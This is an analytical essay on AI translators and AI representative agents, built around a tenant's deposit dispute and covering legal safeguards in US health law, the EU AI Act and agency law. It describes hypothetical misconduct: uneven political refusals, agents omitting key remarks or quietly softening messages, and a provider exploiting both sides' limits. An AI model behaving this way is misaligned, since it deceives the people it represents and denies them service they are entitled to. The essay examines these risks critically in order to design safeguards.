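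Representatives can refuse too, and their refusals of political requests can be uneven. Fortune (2026) reports a test in which ten commercial models received the same requests for political criticism concerning ten countries. They refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China and Turkey, and 14% of those about five freer countries. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none. People who most need help criticising their government could therefore find their agents least willing to write for them. According to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), some refusals cited law or safety, while others were very short and gave no reason.

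### Who pays, and who else is a customer

The person who pays for an intermediary is often not the one who depends on it most. The letting company might offer its tenants a free translation app, and a tenant who can't afford an interpreter would have little choice but to use it. Garcia Ayala and colleagues call this a "prioritization challenge". An AI agent that assists with mediation has to put someone's values first, whether the mediator's, the parties', the host institution's or the paying client's, and it will then conflict with the values of at least one of the others.

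Human translators face the same pressure. *The Effects of Politics and Ideology on the Translation* (Bánhegyi, 2025) concludes that translators of political newspaper articles mainly try to satisfy their clients and reproduce political bias uncritically. But a tenant who distrusts the landlord's interpreter can bring her own to the next meeting. An interpreter who favours one client also affects only their own clients, while software can apply the same preference to every customer at once.

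A provider that represents both sides may also be tempted to use what it knows about one side to favour the other. Suppose the tenant has told her agent that she would settle for €600 of her deposit, and the landlord has told his that he would return up to €1,000. Any figure in that range is within both agents' instructions. If one company runs both agents and landlords are its main customers, it could let the agents settle at €620. Neither agent would have lied or exceeded its instructions, and both people would have approved the result, but the tenant would have lost up to €380 because the company knew both limits. Keeping the two agents' information separate would prevent this, but neither customer can see whether the company does so.

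Even a company with no favourite customer may prefer quick agreements, since long negotiations use more computing time. This preference would help whichever side benefits from haste, often the one with more money.

If one model handled most exchanges, small biases would matter. Suppose a provider handles a million deposit disputes a year and its model moves each settlement €5 towards landlords. No tenant would notice €5, but together tenants would lose €5 million a year. If settlements typically vary by about €200, an outside auditor would need around 13,000 comparable disputes from this provider, and as many from elsewhere, to have a 50% chance of detecting the difference. The provider would already have that much data, but outsiders would have to ask for it. If nearly everyone used the same model, there would be nothing to compare it with.

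### Checks, and what gets past them

The obvious precaution is to have a second, independent translator work from the original. Comparing the translations can expose a missing threat or an invented apology, but honest translators also disagree. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had two systems translate 125 Urdu texts into English, then asked three language models whether each translation was hateful, offensive or normal. Depending on the model, both translations of a text received the same label only 77% to 86% of the time. These texts were among the most likely to provoke disagreement, and one of the systems was weak in Urdu, so translations of everyday letters should agree more often.

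Still, suppose a second translator disagrees about one honest message in five. If 10 messages in 1,000 involve steering and the second translator flags all of them, it will also flag 198 honest ones, so only about one warning in 20 would point to steering. A pattern in the disagreements, such as threats left out of only one side's letters, would be much better evidence than any single disagreement.

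Agreement between two translators can be misleading as well. In Lerner and Yvon's study, models from two companies, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, ranked the political groups almost identically, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. If a second model had the same bias as the first, comparing their translations wouldn't reveal it. A human translator is less likely to share the bias, but costs more and takes longer. A second translation also won't show that a letter arrived a day late.

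Transcripts in both languages solve the problem of delay, provided they record when each message came in and went out. They also let someone investigate long after the conversation. In 2018, a Pennsylvania state trooper and a Spanish-speaking driver passed a phone with Google Translate back and forth. According to rpstranslations, the app left some of the driver's long answers untranslated and turned another into nonsense about a bear and a suitcase. The trooper took the exchange as consent to search. The courts excluded the evidence, and an appeal court upheld that decision in 2021. But a review years later doesn't help a tenant who has already moved out, and it happens only if someone who reads both languages has a reason to check the transcript.

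The trooper already had professionally translated Spanish consent forms in his car. Using a fixed human translation avoids AI translation errors in sentences that are predictable and have serious consequences. The driver's answers would still need live translation because nobody could have prepared them in advance.

An app could also mark its own changes, with a note such as "one insult removed" or a different colour for explanations. This would fix the problem with the Kremlin statements, where readers couldn't tell the speaker's words from the model's. But it relies on the intermediary to report its own changes. A provider that steers on purpose won't mark the sentences that matter, and a model that softens a phrase by default may not mark it because nothing in the process has identified a change. Marks can also reveal too much. A landlord who reads "one admission removed" learns that there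 was an admission.

Asking the speaker to confirm the message before it goes out catches many accidental errors. The tenant would see her letter translated back into Portuguese and could object if it no longer mentioned the solicitor. However, a back-translation can hide an error, and a dishonest app could show her the original letter instead. Checking her own messages also won't reveal whether the app has softened the landlord's replies. The recipient's agreement can be unreliable too. In a 2017 case that the same blog describes, a Kansas trooper used an app that translated "Can I search the car?" into Spanish as something closer to "Can I find the car?" The driver agreed, and a federal court later ruled that he had not clearly consented to a search.

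When each side has its own agent, each can control the translation of what it receives. If every message includes the original text, the landlord's agent can translate the tenant's Portuguese, and her agent can translate his English. A digital signature on each original would show that nobody had altered it on the way. In the carpet example, a letting company with its own translator would read all 70 admissions, so the provider's rule would have no effect.

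Each person would still depend on an agent they can't check, though they would have chosen it themselves. If both agents ran on the same model, they could share its tendencies. For example, if each softened angry language a little, the landlord might not realize that the tenant was angry. The arrangement also doesn't protect the tenant from her own agent. If the agent's provider earned a fee for each settlement, the agent could translate the landlord's offer of €620 into perfect Portuguese but leave out his remark that he might go higher.

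## Legal duties and safeguards

If the Portuguese tenant's agent leaves out the landlord's remark that he might go higher, she can do little about it unless somebody had a legal duty to pass it on. Hospitals and criminal courts have such duties for translation. For representation, the law has detailed rules for people who act for others but very few for software that does the same job.

### Human review in American hospitals

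Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health reform, prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Youdelman and de Kervor (2025) explain in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* that the ban covers national origin, which can include a person's language. They work for the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, and count over 25.6 million people in the United States with limited English. They also say the law reaches virtually every organisation in the health system.

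The detailed duties are in a regulation, 45 CFR 92.201, whose current text is in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*. A hospital must take reasonable steps to give these patients "meaningful access". Language help has to be free, accurate and timely, and must protect the patient's privacy and her ability to decide for herself. The hospital may use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review the result in any of these situations:

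- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Discharge instructions would usually meet all three conditions, while directions to the car park would meet none. The National Law Review notes that many medical documents meet at least one, so a hospital that uses unreviewed translations may often be breaking the rule.

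The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the regulation. *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), guidance for hospitals from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, quotes the definition of a qualified translator. The translator must be impartial, make no changes, omissions or additions, and preserve the "tone, sentiment, and emotional level" of the original. American health law therefore requires translators to preserve register and force as well as content. A person's own claim to speak a language well is not enough alone to qualify them.

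Under the same letter, interpreters should make sure that a patient fully understands the consequences of accepting or refusing a treatment. An interpreter who isn't allowed to add anything can't clarify a doctor's muddled explanation, and would have to ask the doctor to explain again.

The December 2024 letter also allows for emergencies. If an ambulance crew has to treat someone and no other language help is available, it may be reasonable to use machine translation while they look for an interpreter. A qualified human translator must check the output as soon as practicable. Even after treatment has begun, this check could reveal, before anyone prescribes penicillin, that the patient mentioned being allergic to it.

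This allowance has a weak legal basis. The letter isn't binding, and the regulation's emergency exceptions concern people, such as a relative who interprets until a qualified interpreter arrives. A hospital that relies on the letter depends on the department's reading of its own rule, which could change.

The wording also fits documents better than conversations. The regulation refers to the "underlying text", and the letter describes machine translation as text-based. Youdelman and de Kervor read the review duty as covering speech too, but nobody can review a spoken sentence before the patient hears it. Whenever a patient is entitled to interpretation, the hospital must offer a qualified interpreter. The patient may decline, and the regulation doesn't specify whether staff may then rely on an app.

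eCFR still showed the review rule in force on 20 July 2026. A federal court had struck down parts of the wider regulation in October 2025, but only those on gender identity. In June 2026 HHS confirmed that it would go on enforcing the protections for national origin.

On 23 July 2026, HHS made a change that could matter more by limiting its enforcement of Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to intentional discrimination. Title VI also applies to hospitals with federal funding, and HHS had previously used it against practices that harmed one group even if nobody intended the harm. Hospitals probably use unreviewed machine translation to save time or money, and very rarely with the intent to harm Portuguese speakers, so Title VI now offers patients little protection against it.

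A patient who relies on section 1557's separate review rule should be able to cite the missing review without proving a motive. But Youdelman and de Kervor wrote when both laws covered unintentional discrimination, and it is unclear how far HHS will keep that approach for section 1557.

### Notices in California and Texas

When HHS wrote the 2024 regulation, it turned down a request to require human review of all machine translation, and it did not require hospitals to tell patients when they use machine translation. Some states have since required notices.

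California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when health providers use generative AI to write to patients about their health. According to the National Law Review, such a message must carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed or certified health professional reads it first. This review works for a message in English, but a doctor who knows no Portuguese could look over a Portuguese one and miss every mistake. It is also debatable whether an AI that translates a doctor's own words has generated the message.

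The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires disclosure when health services or treatment involve AI. A patient who receives this notice may still not learn which sentences the AI translated or whether anyone checked them.

A second California bill, AB 1242, would have gone further by excluding AI without human review from the legal definitions of "translation", "qualified translator" and "qualified interpreter". The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1242 (Nguyen)* (2025) records that two policy committees approved the bill 10–0 and 11–0. It estimates a cost of $8 million to $10 million a year for the whole bill, which would also have created a language access director post. The California Air Resources Board's *Assembly Bill 1242 (Nguyen, Stephanie), Language Access (2-Year)* (2025) adds that agencies would have had to assess the public's language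 needs every two years.

The bill has not become law. CalMatters' *AB 1242* lists it as "held under submission" in committee on 13 August 2026, which usually ends a bill's chances for the session.

### Consent, police and criminal courts

Courts often consider the quality of a translation only after something has gone wrong. In United States v. Cruz-Zamora (2018), the Kansas case in which an app garbled a trooper's request to search a car, the main issue was the burden of proof. American police who search a car based on the driver's consent must show that he gave it freely and understood what he was agreeing to. Cruz-Zamora had said yes and did not object during the search, but prosecutors couldn't show that he had understood the question.

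They also argued that the trooper had relied on the app in good faith, which sometimes allows courts to admit evidence from an unlawful search. The judge rejected the argument, partly because the trooper could have used a more reliable form of translation.

This makes the side that chose the app and had an alternative bear the consequences of a bad translation. But the driver could challenge the translation only because the trooper found drugs and prosecutors charged him. If the trooper had found nothing, probably no court would have examined the Spanish translation. Calgary's rule has the same limit, since it requires a certified interpreter to review camera translations only when they will be used as evidence.

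Biel describes translation in criminal proceedings as a safeguard of fundamental rights and cites the European Union's Directive 2010/64/EU, which entitles suspects to interpretation and to translations of essential documents, such as charges and judgments. The quality must be good enough to keep the proceedings fair, and suspects can complain if it isn't. The directive doesn't mention machine translation, so the same standard would apply to it. However, a suspect who can't read the original charge may not know that the translation is poor.

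Biel also notes that in many countries legal translators are accountable for the quality of their work through certification, statute or professional codes. An app has no professional licence that can be revoked, so any comparable responsibility has to fall on the people who supply or use it.

### The EU AI Act

The transparency rules in the EU's 2024 AI Act affect translation, although the Act has no chapter on it. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If the deposit dispute took place in Lisbon, a landlord exchanging messages with the tenant's agent would probably be entitled to know that the agent is an AI.

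The Act also requires a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text, except from systems that don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. A translation app may qualify for the exception because a faithful translation changes the words but keeps the meaning. An AI representative that composes its own letters probably won't. An app that softens a threat alters the meaning, so it should lose the exception for those sentences, which are the ones a reader would most want to see marked. In practice, the company first decides whether its own system qualifies.

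"High-risk" systems must meet stricter requirements, including automatic logging, accuracy and human oversight. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing asylum applications, evaluating evidence in criminal investigations and helping judges apply the law, but it doesn't name translation. One of the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, gives translating initial documents as an example of a preparatory task that can fall outside the high-risk category.

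This seems to underestimate the harm a translation error can do. Suppose an asylum seeker says that soldiers threatened her brother, and the translation says that her brother threatened soldiers. Even a careful official will then assess her claim from the wrong story.

An AI mediator is more likely to count as high-risk, because the high-risk list includes systems that help apply the law to the facts in out-of-court dispute resolution. Most high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported that an amending law had delayed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

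### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law governs people who act for others. Its best-known American summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it, although it isn't legislation. English law uses similar ideas of authority.

An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. If the tenant tells her agent to accept nothing less than the full €1,200 deposit and the agent settles for €900, it has acted without actual authority.

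The settlement may still bind her if the agent had apparent authority, which exists when something the principal said or did leads the other side to reasonably believe that the agent may act for her. If she had written to the landlord, "My agent can settle this for me", he could hold her to the €900 because he knew nothing of her private limit. An agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it, since any stranger could then write to the landlord and give her deposit away.

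She can also bind herself afterwards by ratifying the deal. She does this if she learns what the agent agreed to and takes the €900 anyway, and the deal then counts as though she had authorised it from the start.

A human agent who exceeds their authority can be liable for the resulting loss. If the deal binds the person the agent represents, she can claim the missing €300 from the agent. If it doesn't, the landlord can usually claim his loss from the agent, because someone who makes a deal for another person implicitly promises to have the authority to do so. He has no such claim if he knew the agent lacked that authority.

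The duties that Liu turned into a benchmark come from the same body of law, which also forbids an agent from acting for the other side in the same deal unless the principal agrees after learning all the important facts. This rule would prohibit the secret arrangement in which one company knows both sides' limits and lets the tenant's claim settle at €620.

### Why software is not an agent in law

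The tenant's software is not legally her agent, though people may call it that in everyday speech. An agent must consent to act for the principal and under her control, and only a person or an organisation can do that. Software also can't own property or pay damages. The Restatement says that a computer program cannot be an agent, and calls programs "instrumentalities" of the people who use them.

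The term "agent" is confusing because electronic commerce statutes in nearly every American state refer to "electronic agents". Under these statutes, two programs can form a contract even if no human reviews what they do. But the statutes treat the software as a tool whose operations bind the person using it, so an "electronic agent" has no legal duties to its user.

If the tenant's software is only a tool, it has no authority to exceed. A court could treat the acceptance of €900 as her own message, and then the limit she typed into the app would matter no more than a reservation she kept to herself. Another court might apply the rules on human agents by analogy, since the software received instructions and chose how to carry them out. Few court decisions address this question. The table gives the likely results.

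| What she told the landlord beforehand | If a human agent accepts €900 | If her software accepts €900 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "My agent can settle this for me." | The deal binds her. She can claim €300 from the agent. | The deal almost certainly binds her. She can recover €300 only if she has a claim against the provider. |
| Nothing | The deal probably doesn't bind her. The landlord can claim his loss from the agent. | Unsettled. If the court sees the message as hers, she loses €300. If not, the landlord bears his own loss unless the provider is liable. |
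| "Only I can accept an offer." | The deal doesn't bind her. The landlord knew this and has no claim. | The deal probably doesn't bind her, because he had no reason to treat the message as her acceptance. |

Obvious mistakes are easier to resolve. If the software accepts €9 from the landlord instead of €900, he must realise that something has gone wrong, and contract law generally won't let him take advantage of the mistake.

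The table also suggests a simple way for the tenant to protect herself under either theory, which is to tell the landlord at the start that only she can accept an offer. The drawback is that her agent can't close a deal while she is at work.

In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a passenger had relied on the airline's chatbot, which gave him incorrect information about bereavement fares. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate him. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a company's chatbot giving information to a customer. A tenant whose AI representative makes a promise to someone else is in a position closer to the airline's than to the passenger's.

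Making AI systems legal persons would help the tenant only if the law also required them to be backed by assets or insurance. Without that backing, she would be worse off, because the provider could tell her to sue a system that has no money.

### Putting duties on the provider

The tenant's remaining option is a claim against the company that supplied the agent. The company's terms of service may exclude liability for what the agent agrees to. Consumer law limits such exclusions, but challenging one over €300 is hardly worth a lawyer's fee.

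The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and claimants don't have to prove that the maker was careless. A patient harmed by a mistranslated dose might have a claim if she could show that the software was defective. The tenant would have no claim because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss.

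Liu cites papers by Anthony Aguirre and colleagues (2020), Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman (2023), and Noam Kolt (2025) that argue AI agents should be designed as fiduciaries. Such an agent should put the user's interests first, as a lawyer or trustee must. A design principle alone does not give users anyone to sue. A legislature or court would have to impose the duty on the provider, which has money and controls the model.

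A fiduciary duty would require an AI agent's provider to avoid or disclose conflicts of interest, including fees that reward a quick deal. It would not guarantee good results. Human agents owe the care that competent agents normally take, and under the same standard a provider could defend a bad settlement by showing that it had tested the system sensibly.

In a 2019 article, the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a serious objection to Jack Balkin's earlier proposal of this type, which concerned social media and search companies. They argued that directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a company funded by advertising can't easily put its users first. Balkin replied that companies must obey the law before they pursue profits, and that duties to users would be part of that law. His reply is more convincing for a paid representative than for a social network. A company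 can make money without betraying the tenant if it charges her a flat fee to negotiate for her, but not if it gives her a free agent and charges landlords.

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar propose "agent advocates", which are controlled by their users instead of by the large internet platforms. They expect platform-run agents to increase surveillance and make it harder for users to leave. Agent advocates would require public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns, open standards so that agents can work with different services, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out rival agents. Under such rules, if the letting company ran an online portal for deposit disputes, it would have to let the tenant's own agent use it.

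An agent advocate removes the provider's motive to favour landlords, but it doesn't help the tenant read English. It may also leave her with nobody to sue. If she runs a free model on her own computer and it gives away €300, the people who published the model probably owe her nothing. A paid service with fiduciary duties gives her less control but a better chance of compensation. If independent companies ran advocates for a fee and accepted those duties, she could have some control and some chance of compensation.

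### Notices, transcripts and access to a human

Other proposals leave the provider's duties as they are and give people more information or a way out.

| Proposal | What it could do in the deposit dispute | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure that an agent is speaking | The landlord knows to confirm important terms with the tenant. | It doesn't reveal which sentences are wrong. |
| Access to transcripts | A court or adviser can compare what each side wrote with what the other received. | Somebody has to read them, in both languages. |
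| A right to a human | The tenant can insist on an interpreter, and the landlord on her own confirmation. | Interpreters may be scarce, and she may have good reasons to avoid speaking to him. |
| Audits by language | A regulator can find out that Portuguese users get worse translations. | The results come too late for her own letter. |

A common complaint about disclosure is that it shifts responsibility for catching errors to the people least able to catch them. A patient who reads "this translation may contain errors" has a new worry but no way to find the errors. If the notice is in English, she may not be able to read it.

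American law has both a good and a bad approach to warnings and human review. Under the HHS Office for Civil Rights letter, patients should get a warning when a text is too minor to need human review, so the warning never replaces review of an important document. Under AB 3030, a provider may choose either a disclaimer or human review, and the disclaimer is much cheaper.

Disclosure is more useful when it reaches someone who can act on it. A landlord who knows that an AI wrote his tenant's letter can ask her to confirm the date and the sum in figures. He also has a good legal reason to know, since he may need to check what the agent is allowed to agree to. The tenant might prefer him not to know, because some agents reveal their principal's negotiating limit under questioning, and he could try to get hers. But his claim to know seems stronger, because without disclosure he would be relying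 on promises without knowing where they came from.

Transcripts shift the burden to someone else only if that person can get them. Each side should have the messages sent in both directions, in the original and in translation. The tenant's private instructions to her agent should stay out of the shared record because they would reveal her limit to the landlord. A court might still order her to hand over those instructions in a lawsuit, since conversations with an AI may not be protected as conversations with a lawyer are.

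Storing transcripts also risks leaks. Biel recalls that in 2017 the Norwegian oil company Statoil used a free online translator, and its contracts, dismissal letters and passwords became searchable on Google. Deleting transcripts early limits such leaks but may destroy evidence needed in a dispute. Organisations that use high-risk systems under the EU AI Act must keep their logs for at least six months, but the appeal in the Pennsylvania search case ended about three years after the traffic stop. One solution is to delete transcripts early unless either side reports a dispute.

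A right to a human already exists in American hospitals, which must offer a qualified interpreter to patients who need one. Such a right is harder to apply to agents that represent people. If a landlord could insist on dealing with his tenant in person, a tenant who uses an agent because she speaks no English or is afraid of him could lose that help. A narrower right would let him ask her to confirm an agreement herself, through an interpreter if necessary. He would then have a reliable promise, and she wouldn't have to negotiate face to face.

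### Audits by language

Average scores can hide poor service to small groups. Suppose 90% of a hospital's translated instructions are in Spanish, and 1% of those contain serious errors. The other 10% are in various languages, and 11% of those contain serious errors. The overall rate of serious errors is 2%, which looks acceptable. An audit that reported each language separately would show the difference. Biel cites a 2022 evaluation by Stefaniak, which found that eTranslation, the European Commission's own system, varied widely in its handling of legal terms across the EU's 24 official languages.

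The languages that most need an audit are the hardest to audit because each hospital translates so few documents into them. If a hospital translates 40 instruction sheets into Armenian in a year and a reviewer finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 7% at the usual 95% confidence level. The hospital would need about 300 sheets without a serious error to be confident that the rate was below 1%. Hospitals could reach that number by pooling their results, or a regulator could commission one audit for all of them.

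Voluntary audits carry a legal risk for hospitals because HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. A hospital that keeps using its Armenian translations after finding that they are much worse than its Spanish ones has created evidence against itself. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a hospital not to audit. Making audits compulsory would remove that choice, and giving hospitals time to fix the problems they find would reduce the legal risk of an honest audit.

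### When compulsory review leaves people with nothing

The strongest practical argument against compulsory human review is the shortage of reviewers. *What the New U.S. Civil Rights Language Access Report Means for Healthcare*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a report by the US Commission on Civil Rights, lists both the difficulty of finding qualified interpreters and translators, especially for less common languages, and overreliance on AI without clear quality controls. In a survey it cites, 30% of adults with limited English who had used health care in the past three years had trouble understanding a provider's instructions.

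An invented example shows when review can backfire. Suppose that 10% of patients will seriously misunderstand their instructions without any translation, 2% with an unreviewed machine translation and 0.5% with a reviewed one. Reviewers are available for 70 patients out of 100, and the rest get nothing. The hospital should then expect

70 × 0.5% + 30 × 10% = 3.35

serious misunderstandings, compared with two if it had given everyone the unreviewed version. On these figures, compulsory review does better only if reviewers can reach more than about 84 patients in 100.

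American hospitals, however, can't legally give those 30 patients nothing. They must provide meaningful access as well as review, which pushes them to find more reviewers or save them for the texts that matter most. A private landlord has no duty to translate, so if the law required him to have every machine translation reviewed, he would probably write to his tenants only in English. Compulsory review therefore makes most sense where translation is also compulsory.

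Cost is a weaker objection to using professional interpreters than scarcity. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the Commission's report found that professional interpreters can shorten hospital stays and reduce readmissions enough to lower spending, even after their fees. But a hospital that can't find an Armenian interpreter can't get those savings for its Armenian-speaking patients.

Review can also become a formality. Biel warns that fluent AI text creates an "illusion of quality", so people tend to accept it, and that clients expect human translators to correct machine output faster and for less money. A tired reviewer with 200 pages to check may overlook a missing "not". The law could require evidence that reviewers find errors, for instance from tests that plant a few known mistakes in their work.

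A translation app that is the right choice in an ambulance could be the wrong one for a consent form when there is time to find an interpreter. Emerson (2026), in *Lost in translation*, an opinion column in the Irish Times, argues that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. Emergencies are demanding, but they are also where a machine compares best with the alternative, because waiting for an interpreter can be dangerous. A patient deciding whether to have an operation next month can wait a day for one.

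### Loyalty and other people

An agent that is perfectly loyal to the tenant may harm everyone else. Agency law addresses the worst of these harms. A human agent has no duty to follow unlawful instructions and remains liable for their own fraud even if the principal ordered it. A fiduciary duty on providers could carry the same limits, so a provider couldn't excuse a receipt its agent forged by saying the agent was being loyal.

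Lawful harm is harder to address. Suppose the tenant wants a new flat, and her agent books all ten viewing slots so that nobody else can see it. The agent hasn't lied or broken a promise, and she is more likely to get the flat. If every applicant's agent did the same, the slots would go to whoever had the fastest software.

Asking agents to be a little disloyal would be a poor solution. The tenant wouldn't know when her agent was holding back, and the company that made the agent would decide whose interests came before hers. The letting company could instead limit each applicant to one viewing. That rule would apply equally to every agent, and the tenant could read it in advance.
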